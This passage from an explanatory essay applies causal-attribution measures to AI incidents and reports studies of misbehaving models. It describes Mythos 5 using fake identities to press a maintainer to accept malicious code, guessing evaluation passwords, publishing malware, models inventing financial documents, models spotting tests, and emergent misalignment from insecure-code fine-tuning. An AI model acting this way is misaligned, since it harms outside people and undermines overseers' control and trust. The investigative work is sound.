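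They also point out that PN and PS suit different purposes. A court asks whether the harm would have happened anyway, so it needs PN. A planner needs PS to judge what will happen if the cause stays in place, and PN to judge what removing it would achieve. A developer investigating an incident may be in both positions, having to explain the note to a customer and decide whether to use the same verifier for the next model.

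### When causes interact

Another cause may have contributed alongside the flawed verifier (A). Suppose, with new figures, that the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning (B) also contained invented paperwork.

| Probability of the event | Without A | With A |
|---|---|---|
| Without B | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| With B | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The actual training included both A and B. Removing A would lower the probability from 0.20 to 0.04, so the fraction for A is 0.80. Removing B would lower it to 0.05, so the fraction for B is 0.75. The two fractions add up to 1.55.

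The arithmetic is correct. When both causes are present, 20 models in every 100 invent documents. In one breakdown that fits all four probabilities, 1 of those 20 would have done so anyway, 4 needed only A, 3 needed only B and 12 needed both. The 12 count towards both A's fraction (16 out of 20) and B's (15 out of 20).

Epidemiologists have long known that the fractions of cases attributable to different causes can add up to any amount, because a single case can have more than one cause. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer of 1 case per 100,000 person-years for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for people who only drink, 4 for people who only smoke and 12 for people who do both. In this last group, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to alcohol. They also describe a dispute from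 the 1970s, when scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures accounted for as much as 40% of cancer. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol left much less than 40% to explain. Whatever the true figure, this reply was fallacious, because it assumed that each case of cancer has only one cause.

So the fractions cannot serve as shares of blame. Subtracting the causes one at a time doesn't produce such shares either, because the result depends on the order. Together, A and B raise the probability by 0.19. A accounts for 0.16 of this if we remove A first, but only 0.04 if we remove B first. Averaging the two orders gives 0.10 for A and 0.09 for B, which adds up to 0.19, but we weight the orders equally by convention, not because of anything in the data.

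Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, propose a way to divide compensation that makes this decision explicit. Suppose one contractor built the verifier and another wrote the demonstrations. In the breakdown above, the verifier's builder would pay for the 20% of cases that needed only A, the demonstrations' writer for the 15% that needed only B, and they would split the cost of the 60% that needed both. The remaining 5% would have happened anyway. Greenland and Robins regard the split as a legal question that science can't answer. At the time they wrote, American courts in effect usually held asbestos companies responsible for every lung cancer that asbestos and smoking had caused together.

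The cause an investigator blames can also depend on which factors vary among the cases compared. Rothman and Greenland use the example of a strain of chicken that develops yellow legs if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white corn concludes that diet is responsible. Similarly, a developer who tests several models on one task tends to blame the training, while a customer who uses one model for several tasks tends to blame the task.

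Fractions can also add up to too little. In another of Pearl's examples, two perfect marksmen fire at a prisoner on their captain's signal. Neither shot was necessary, because the other would have killed him, but each was sufficient. Training data often contain near-duplicates, which can work the same way. If either of two copies of a document is enough to teach a behaviour, each has a fraction of zero, and an investigator who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither mattered.

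### Epidemiologists, courts and the doubling of risk

The fraction of attributable risk can also leave out cases that an exposure caused to happen earlier. Greenland and Robins distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred by a given date without the exposure, from all the cases to which the exposure contributed. They imagine that 24 former military personnel develop leukaemia within twenty years of a nuclear test, when 18 cases would be expected without the radiation. The excess is 6 of the 24 cases, or a quarter. If the radiation caused harmful mutations in 6 people and did not affect the rest, it contributed to only those 6 cases. But if it instead brought every case forward by five years, it contributed to all 24, although only 6 would otherwise have occurred after the twenty-year period.

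Both accounts predict the same number of cases, so a larger study would not help to choose between them. Choosing would require knowing how radiation causes leukaemia. The difference between 0.25 and 1 matters in law because, as *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains, courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later or not at all. In training, an early batch of data might likewise teach a model to invent documents before later batches would have done so. FAR at the end of training would then be zero, even though the model learned the behaviour from the early batch.

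In civil cases a claimant usually has to show that causation is more likely than not. FAR exceeds one half when PR, which epidemiologists call the relative risk, exceeds 2, and some courts have adopted this threshold as a rule. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about swine flu vaccine and the nerve disorder Guillain–Barré syndrome. The court held that a relative risk above 2 meant a greater than 50% chance that vaccination was responsible for a given case, which satisfied the burden of proof. Other judges have resisted this reasoning. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

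South Korea's Supreme Court went further in a case about smoking and lung cancer. It held that a statistical link could not establish the cause of one person's disease as long as other risk factors might be responsible. Broadbent (2015) replies in *Epidemiological evidence in law* that the court confused proving that causation is probable with proving that it is certain. If smokers are 20 times as likely to develop lung cancer, the probability that smoking caused a typical smoker's cancer is at least 1 − 1/20, or 95%. This figure applies only if the claimant is typical of the people studied, and a court should weigh it alongside any other evidence about the case.

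On Broadbent's reply, a relative risk above 2 can show that causation is more likely than not, but one below 2 can't show the opposite, because the fraction is only a lower bound on the probability of causation. Pearl analyses data on childhood leukaemia in Utah, where 30 of 69,160 children with high exposure to fallout from nuclear tests died of the disease, compared with 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. PR is therefore 1.6 and FAR is about 0.375. A rule that required a doubled risk would reject every family's claim, although the probability of causation might be well over one half. Greenland and Robins warn that using excess cases to apply a 50% threshold is biased against claimants for this reason.

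A threshold also magnifies errors in the estimates. In the wildfire study by Chou and colleagues, the models' highest probability ratio for a typical extreme day was 1.47 times their lowest. A spread of that size could run from 1.7 to 2.5, for example, and a doubling rule would be met at 2.5 but not at 1.7.

Orrin Hatch, then a US senator, proposed replacing the threshold with partial payments equal to the attributable fraction of each exposed person's loss. This removes the jump at 50%, but the court would still have to decide whether the leukaemia patients in the earlier example should receive 25% of their losses or all of them.

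### When the event almost never happens without the cause

As p0 approaches zero with p1 fixed, PR grows without limit, FAR and PN approach 1, and PS approaches p1. If no model trained with the sound verifier would invent a document, the flawed verifier was certainly necessary for the credit note, even though only 20% of models trained with it would invent a document.

FAR is much less sensitive than PR to errors in a very small p0. For the Texas summer of 2011, the estimate that Wehner rejects implies a PR of about two million, while his lower bound is 16. That lower bound already implies a FAR of at least 0.94, and the higher PR could add only 0.06. A rough lower bound on PR can therefore be enough for an investigator who wants to know whether a cause was probably necessary.

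Establishing that p0 is small can still be difficult. If 100 independent counterfactual runs produce no event, p0 may be as high as about 0.03. That bound is low enough when p1 is 0.20, since FAR is then at least 0.85. But when p1 is 0.001, 100 runs are too few to establish that the suspected cause raised the probability at all.

### Doubtful assumptions about training data

Assuming that a cause never prevents the event turns a range for the probability of necessity (PN) into a single number. Pearl says that this assumption is generally untestable and has to rest on knowledge of the mechanism. He notes that it may fail even for radiation, which might benefit some people, since doctors use it to treat cancer.

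The assumption is much less plausible for training data. A document might describe a clerk who balanced the books with invented credit notes and went to prison for it. A model might learn the technique from it or learn that the technique is wrong, and which lesson dominates may vary from seed to seed. Suppose that, out of 100 seeds, 10 lead to invented notes only with the document in the training data, 8 only without it, 2 in both cases and 80 in neither. Then p1 is 0.12, p0 is 0.10, PR is 1.2 and FAR is 0.17. But 10 of the 12 models that invent notes after training on the document would not have done so without it, so PN is 0.83. Even a document that made invented notes less common overall could be necessary for a particular incident.

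Pearl gives an extreme example in which the probabilities don't constrain PN at all. You bet on heads, a fair coin comes up heads, and you win a dollar. Your chance of winning was one half whichever way you bet, so FAR is zero. If the bookmaker pays for correct guesses, you would have lost by betting on tails, so PN is 1. If the bookmaker ignores your bet and pays whenever the coin comes up heads, you would have won anyway, so PN is 0. You can't tell the two bookmakers apart from any record of wins and losses under each bet, so you have to know the payout rule.

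A developer could try to measure PN directly by training twice from each of many seeds, with and without the document, and counting the seeds for which the outcomes differ. But the count may mostly reflect chance, because removing any document may affect a rare behaviour in much the same way as changing the seed. If the outcomes of the two runs are unrelated, PN is 1 − p0. For an irrelevant document and a behaviour that occurs in 10% of models, p1 and p0 are both 0.10, so FAR is 0 and PN is 0.90. By this measure, almost every document in the training data was probably necessary for the incident. That may be true in the "but for" sense, but it gives the developer no reason to remove one document rather than another.

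Random sampling of the model's answers adds to the problem. Pearl shows that the probability of necessity (PN) has no unique value when the circumstances determine only the probability of an outcome. An investigator can remove this ambiguity by deciding that the same random draws would have occurred in the counterfactual case, but a different choice about what to hold fixed may give a different PN. The probability ratio doesn't depend on this choice, because it is calculated from how often the event happens under each condition, without pairing individual runs.

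## How often would the same model do it again?

The cheapest way to estimate an incident's probability is to replay it many times and count how often the model does the same thing. Each replay starts the same trained model from the beginning or the middle of the recorded incident and draws new random tokens from there. A set of replays is an ensemble, like the climate scientists' set of simulated summers. Replays require no training, so a developer that can't afford a second training run can still afford hundreds of them. In the credit note example, replays of the month with the 40-euro gap would estimate the probability of 0.03.

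A developer who fails to reproduce an incident in twenty replays has learned very little about how unusual it was. If the true probability of an invented note is 0.03, there is a 54% chance that twenty replays will produce none.

### Which outcomes count as the same event

The exact text of an incident has almost no chance of recurring. If a model gave each of the 1,000 tokens in a short transcript a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole text would be 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. Comparing such probabilities between two models would mostly measure style. If a change in training raised the probability of each token from 0.9 to 0.91, the text would become about 63,000 times as probable, although the model might be no more likely to invent paperwork.

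Investigators need to define the event as a class of behaviour, such as inventing any financial document. They also need a threshold for deciding borderline cases, such as a note that the model drafts and then deletes, and a grader, the person or program that applies these rules to each replay.

The rate also depends on what counts as one opportunity. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported on four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three of them, involving six runs, in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one run in 23,500. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven such runs in total, or one in 69 million. The second rate is presumably lower because most of those tasks gave the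 model no chance to do anything similar.

Choosing the definition after reading the transcript biases the result. A narrow definition that includes every odd detail makes the incident look like a fluke, and a broad one makes it look like a habit. An investigator who tries twenty definitions and keeps the one with the most striking contrast will often be reporting noise. The remedy is to write down the definition before running any replays, and to report results for more than one threshold. The count should also exclude the original incident, which was chosen for study because it happened. If twenty replays produce no event, adding the original would raise the estimate from zero to about 5%. Climate scientists usually leave the event they are studying out of the statistical fit for the same reason.

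### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested how well seven models could solve hacking exercises on simulated networks. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

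Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. That is 21%, and if the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 35%. They weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and other material online with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them. One run could make misconduct in the next more likely, so the 43 runs contain less information than 43 independent trials, and the interval should be wider.

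The 43 runs also differed in their instructions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an article on a technology news site, explains that some instructions mistakenly prohibited the network needed for the intended solution. In 7 of 10 runs with this error, Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route. The overall rate of 21% is therefore an average over easier and harder situations, and would change with the mix.

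It also combines very different conduct. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the other eight runs, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the evaluation. If only the sustained campaign against the maintainer counts, the rate is 1 in 43, or about 2%, with an interval from below 1% to about 12%. Counting actions instead of runs would be worse, because 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued came from Mythos 5 and most of them were part of one connected series.

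### Replaying the incident

AISI then replayed the most serious run (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the surrounding software periodically replaces the record with a summary, a step called compaction. The researchers produced such a summary for the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. Another AI model invented the responses of the websites and tools, so nothing reached the real internet.

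The researchers wanted to know how much evidence it would take to stop the attack. They first replaced words in the summary that wrongly described real people as simulated. Then they added between zero and 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels in this range, for a total of 225 per model. An AI grader sorted the outcomes into five categories, which the researchers reduced to two. They counted completing, attempting or preparing a harmful action against the maintainer as continuing the attack.

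Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays with all 16 clarifications in place, a result compatible with a true rate as low as 89%. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Most replays stopped only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25.

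In replays starting just before the attack, Mythos 5 nearly always went ahead. If the simulation was realistic enough, the chance difference between this run and the other 42 probably arose earlier, while the model was failing to solve the exercise and looking for another way in.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises to find out whether the behaviour was specific to this transcript. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and named a permitted target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

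| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The measured rate depends heavily on which stage counts as the behaviour. Delivery was the last of five stages. The mildest was investigating an outsider's project, which all eight models did frequently, so counting that stage would have hidden most of the difference between them. A rate of zero also does not always reflect restraint. When GPT-5.5 abandoned an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 might well have a higher rate in an easier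 exercise.

Mythos 5's rate is 21% in the original exercises, 60% in the new scenarios and 100% in the replays with 16 clarifications. The three rates are based on different starting points and different definitions of the event, and none is an estimate of how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary use.

Anthropic examined the nine Mythos 5 runs independently. XenoSpectrum reports that both analyses found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models compared and newer models much less aggressive. It also reports that the model attacked less often when it recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once it had begun an attack.

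The two organisations differ on why the newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developer intends, may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be testing its conduct, but Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher rates in the later Claude models. Either explanation could account for the fall in the attack rate, so investigators couldn't tell which is right by running more replays of the same kind. They would need scenarios that the newer models don't recognise as tests.

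### Changing what the model has read

A replay can also be an experiment if the investigator edits the transcript and keeps everything else the same. Anthropic did this for its own incidents, all of which began with a misconfigured exercise. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was. In one incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

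Anthropic restarted this transcript at two early points, before and during the decision to publish, and edited the preceding tool output to make the setting look more real or more artificial. At the later point, evidence that the setting was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. But it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays, whichever evidence it received. At the earlier point, it did so in between 74% and 89% of replays, again with no clear effect from the evidence.

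A blunter edit worked better. When Anthropic added a line to the tool output stating that the machine was on the public internet, the model never published the software by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Placement may explain why this line had an effect when AISI's 16 clarifications changed nothing. Anthropic put its line in the most recent output, whereas AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work, and another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that position matters.

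In that experiment Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in 55%. After two turns it stopped in 45%, and after three in 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent actions outweigh an earlier instruction.

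We can use these figures to calculate a probability ratio for one feature of the situation. The suspected cause is the absence of a reminder, and the event is that the model carries on. Then p1 is 1. If the counterfactual reminder comes last, p0 is 0.10, so PR is 10 and FAR is 0.90. If it comes three turns earlier, p0 is 0.60, so PR is about 1.7 and FAR is 0.40. FAR, the share of the probability that the missing reminder accounts for, therefore depends on where in the transcript we put the counterfactual reminder.

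Replays can also show that good behaviour was lucky. In another of these incidents, an internal research model broke into other companies' systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped by itself. Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point for up to ten actions, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. It never stopped when the company name was fictitious. Someone who read only the original transcript might have concluded that the model reliably stops when it recognises a real victim.

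Before the attack, the same model had spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, and had wrongly decided that they were a replica of the internet. This mistake was typical of the model, which reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays of that period. Anthropic also gave it a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it. With that command available, the model abandoned the task within four turns in every replay when its original target shut down. The lack of a way out was therefore probably a "but for" cause of what followed.

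### Replays as storylines

Replaying from the middle of a transcript resembles the storyline approach in climate science, with the recorded transcript in place of the observed weather pattern. Replaying from the first token is closer to the probabilistic approach, because the model can take a different course. Nicholas Leach's team moved between the two by starting its heatwave forecasts days or months ahead, and an investigator can do the same by starting replays at several points. A sharp rise in the incident's probability between two starting points would show which stretch of the transcript mattered most. Replays from later points take less time, which matters because the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

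The climate scientists' warning about storylines also applies to transcripts, because almost any edit could make the incident less likely, whatever the edit says. Anthropic's experiments on the research model included a check for this. The model stopped in every replay when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the setting was real, in 14% of replays with a neutral opening, and in 5.5% with no insertion. Some of the difference between 14% and 5.5% may be chance, but 14% is the fairer baseline for judging the effect of the statement. Making edits in both directions, towards a real setting and towards a simulated one, helps for the same reason that simulating both a cooler and a warmer world does.

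### What can distort the rate

Anthropic acknowledges that some of the misconduct in its replays may simply continue harmful behaviour already in the transcript. This problem is worse when a different model takes over, because it has to decide whether to abandon an attack that another model began. In AISI's replays of the July incident, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 all frequently continued Mythos 5's attack, but in the 100 new scenarios, where they would have had to start one, they attempted delivery in 1% of runs or fewer. How often a model continues an attack is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would start one.

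Models may also notice that the replay is artificial. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's new scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay results. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may attack more often than it would in reality, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may attack less often. Discarding every transcript that mentions a simulation would not solve this, because Mythos 5 described its real victims as simulated during the actual incident.

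Repeated samples from the same situation are less informative than their number suggests. Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 at many points in a transcript and notes that extra samples from the same points would have added little precision, because answers from one point tend to agree. Replaying one transcript a hundred times can give a very precise rate for that transcript but little information about what the model would do on another customer's task.

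Correlation also affects what a rate implies over a longer period. The research model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. If each further block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 300 actions 82% of the time. But if its decisions all depended on a course it had already settled on, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and finding out would require longer replays.

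Finally, the grader makes mistakes. Both organisations used AI models to classify most of their results, since there were too many for people to read. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, reasoning that a grader's errors affect both sides of a comparison. This is reasonable for common behaviour but fails for rare behaviour. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replays. If the true rate is 0.1%, then 10,000 replays will contain 10 events, and the grader will flag 9 of them plus about 100 harmless replays. The measured rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. If removing some cause halves the true rate, the measured rate falls only to 1.04%, so the measured probability ratio is 1.04 when the real one is 2. For rare events, people have to check the flagged cases before anyone calculates a ratio.

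### Behaviours too rare to observe

Sometimes an ensemble produces no events at all. If the true probability is p and the replays are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in n replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 replays without an event, the limit is about 1%. Opus 5.5, for example, attempted no deliveries in 300 runs of AISI's new scenarios. But those runs were 100 scenarios repeated three times each. If the three repetitions always had the same outcome, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the limit would be 3%. In either case, the runs would almost certainly have missed a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, which a widely used model would produce every day.

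Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 by brute force would take about 300,000 independent replays without an event. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that climate scientists use to study the hottest days. Prompts differ in how likely they are to produce a given behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in a million can produce nothing alarming in a test and still provide information about the tail of the distribution of these probabilities across prompts.

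The method estimates this probability p for each of a moderate number of prompts. If the behaviour is a specific text, a program can calculate p by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which is much cheaper than waiting for the text to appear. Jones and colleagues then convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Researchers fit this line to the highest scores in the test set and extend it to the much larger number of prompts a model will receive in use.

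Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst of 100 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. This tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, and if the straight line holds, each further tenfold increase does the same. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a probability of about 0.002, the worst of 100,000 about 0.017 and the worst of a million about 0.065. A behaviour that never appeared in testing would therefore have roughly a 1 in 15 chance of appearing each time someone used the worst of the million prompts.

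Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecasts assume that the test prompts resemble those users will send, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Climate scientists run the same risk when they extend a fitted curve, as with the Texas heat of 2011. The method is easiest to apply to short exchanges. For an agent that works for 20 hours, estimating the probability of a behaviour for even one starting prompt may take hundreds of runs.

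### The same weights every time

Replays can vary the model's input, its tools and the tokens it samples, but not its weights. They can therefore estimate how much a missing reminder contributed to an incident, but they can't identify what in training was responsible. Replays of the credit note case would give a rate of 0.03 whether the tendency came from the flawed verifier or from the fine-tuning demonstrations.

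Replays of the company's own model don't even supply p1 for the training recipe. They would give a rate of 0.03 in a month with a gap, but only four in ten models trained by the recipe have the tendency, so the recipe's rate in such a month is 0.012.

Mythos 5.1, a later release, attempted far fewer deliveries than Mythos 5, but the comparison doesn't isolate any one part of their training, and the models also differ in how readily they recognise a test. Anthropic, which has the training data, looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause. Estimating p0 for a suspected part of training requires training a model without it and running the same replays on that model. The number of replays each new model needs depends on how often the behaviour occurs in the original model. A behaviour that occurs in 60% of replays will probably show up within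 the first few, while one that occurs in 0.1% needs about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

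## What happens when training is rerun without the suspected cause?

Climate scientists estimate p0 by simulating many summers without greenhouse gas emissions. The direct counterpart for AI is to train many models with the suspected cause and many without it, run the same replays on all of them, and compare how often the event occurs. For the credit note, one group would be trained with the flawed verifier and the other with a sound one, and each model within a group would have its own seed. The comparison is unconfounded because the developer decides which runs get which verifier. However, it is expensive because every model in both groups must be newly trained.

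### Three ways to rerun training

Full retraining starts from random weights and keeps only the recipe fixed, so the resulting ensemble is a sample of all the models the recipe could have produced.

A fork continues training from a checkpoint saved just before the suspected data or stage, with it in one branch and without it in the other. Both branches share everything the model had learned up to that point. A fork therefore comes closer to testing whether the verifier made a difference to the actual model, given what it had already learned. It also takes less compute than a full rerun, and Anthropic used one in its investigation of Mythos 5. But multiple forks from one checkpoint are not independent training runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), which reports experiments on models trained without chosen data, treats everything that starts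 from one run as repeated measurements of that run.

The option that needs the least computing power is to run the whole experiment on smaller models. This works well for some outcomes. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. They also cite cases where such predictions failed after a change in the training data or other settings. A small model can't be used to study a behaviour that appears only in large ones, and the only way to check whether a small model's result carries over to a larger one is to train a larger one.

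| Method | What it holds fixed | Cost per model | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The recipe, apart from the suspected cause | A complete training run | p1 and p0 for the recipe |
| Fork from a checkpoint | The recipe and the weights at the fork | The training after the fork | p1 and p0 for continuations of one run |
| Smaller models | A scaled-down recipe | A small fraction of a full run | p1 and p0 for small models, and for large ones only if size doesn't alter the effect |

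As a shortcut, researchers sometimes fine-tune a finished model on the suspected data instead of retraining without it. König and colleagues warn that this can measure a different effect. Fine-tuning usually repeats the data several times at the end of training, whereas pretraining typically shows the model each document once, and the model forgets most early examples. Privacy studies that use fine-tuning therefore tend to overestimate how much a model leaks from its pretraining data.

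Researchers can even estimate the average effect of training on a document without a second run, by comparing how one model treats documents that were in its training data with how it treats similar documents that were not. The effect of any particular document may be far from this average. The method also assumes that training on one document doesn't change how the model handles another, which is doubtful when all of them adjust the same weights.

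### One passage in one batch

Investigators often want to know whether a single document caused a behaviour. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of one passage directly. They trained 32 copies of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each run took 9.8 hours and covered about 2.5 billion tokens of web text in 9,536 steps, with 256 rows of text per batch.

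At step 200 they replaced one row of one batch with a fixed text containing a 194-token passage. There were four conditions, each with the same eight seeds:

- a fluent passage about Jimmie Nicol, a real drummer who briefly joined the Beatles and whose full name appears four times in the training data
- a fluent passage about an invented Beatles pianist, Gizmo Harrington, whose name never appears
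- a passage of random keyboard characters
- no replacement, which gave each seed an unaltered twin

Speck and Shepard matched the two fluent passages so that each changed the batch's gradient by almost the same amount. They confirmed that, for each seed, all four models had identical weights at step 199. Any later difference between them must therefore come from the replaced row.

Each model learned its passage from one exposure. Fifty steps later, models trained on the Harrington passage predicted it better than models trained on the Nicol passage did, by 0.039 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, and 0.039 nats corresponds to about 4% more probability for each token.) On the Nicol passage, the models trained on it had an advantage of 0.044 nats per token. Both advantages appeared in all eight seeds.

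By the end of training, neither effect was detectable. The estimates were 0.0095 nats for Harrington (p = 0.25) and −0.0093 for Nicol (p = 0.71). With eight seeds, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a final effect of 0.025 nats for Harrington or 0.079 for Nicol. It would probably have detected the early Harrington effect if that effect had lasted. The early Nicol effect was smaller than 0.079 nats, so the evidence that it faded is weaker.

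By the end of training, an altered model's weights were 44% as far from its twin's as the weights of two models with different seeds were from each other. Nearly all of this distance had built up by the middle of training, while the model's memory of the passage was fading. The random characters moved the weights about as far as the fluent passages did. Yet the altered models and their twins behaved similarly. Speck and Shepard blended the weights of each pair in varying proportions and measured how much worse the blends predicted text than the two originals. The drop in performance was only 3% of the drop from blending models with different seeds. A large change in the weights is therefore poor evidence that a document changed the model's behaviour.

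The experiment also shows why an investigator who removes one document needs a control. At the final step, some altered models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never read. An investigator who only compared models with and without the replaced row would have attributed this difference to the passage. The control is a set of runs in which an unrelated text replaces the suspected document. If the behaviour changes just as often in those runs, the document's content was not responsible, even though removing it changed the outcome.

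This result is discouraging for a developer who wants to blame an incident on one early document, but it isn't conclusive. Speck and Shepard tested one model size, one insertion point and one pair of fluent passages. A document that appears near the end of training, or in hundreds of near-copies, might have a lasting effect, and larger models may retain more from a single exposure. They also measured how well the model predicted a passage, and a 124-million-parameter model that has only been pretrained can't keep accounts or run an attack. The experiment therefore can't show whether one document could cause a capable agent to invent a credit note.

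### Fine-tuning on a narrow fault

Larger datasets can change a model's behaviour dramatically. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

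The comparison with the original model shows that something in the fine-tuning was responsible, but not what. Betley and colleagues therefore fine-tuned further models on control datasets. One contained secure code, to test whether any fine-tuning on code would have the same effect. Another contained the same insecure code as the first experiment, but users had asked for it to be insecure, for instance for teaching. A third taught the model to comply with harmful requests. None produced similar broad misalignment. If the researchers had run only the secure-code control, they would probably have blamed the insecure code. The teaching version shows that the code alone can't explain the result, and they suggest that the model learned from the apparent intent behind the answers.

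The effect recurs across seeds. Betley and colleagues repeated the comparison of secure and insecure code with five seeds on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and the two groups separated after about 40 training steps. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, changed during training. No schedule produced a model that behaved clearly better and had learned the training data equally well.

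Model size matters much more. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1 but close to zero for weaker models. A developer who tested the insecure code on a weaker model instead would have concluded that it was harmless. The effect of size also depends on the data, because other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in models with only 0.5 billion parameters by training them on bad advice instead of code.

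Later experiments show that the right control is harder to choose. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept the content of several harmful datasets but changed the format, turning bad medical advice into computer functions and insecure code into advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average, so the format accounted for much of the effect. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers produced more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers produced some. A researcher who compared the model trained on downvoted answers only with a model that had no fine-tuning would blame the bad answers for all of the misalignment, including the part that upvoted answers also produce.

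Removing the visibly bad examples may not remove the cause either. Betley and colleagues also induced misalignment with lists of numbers written by a model that had instructions to be evil. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a similar experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers filtered out 34 such numbers, but training on the remaining lists could still cause misalignment. So if a developer filters a dataset, retrains and sees the same behaviour, the dataset may still be responsible. Replacing the whole dataset with one from a different source is a safer test.

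### Changing the pretraining data

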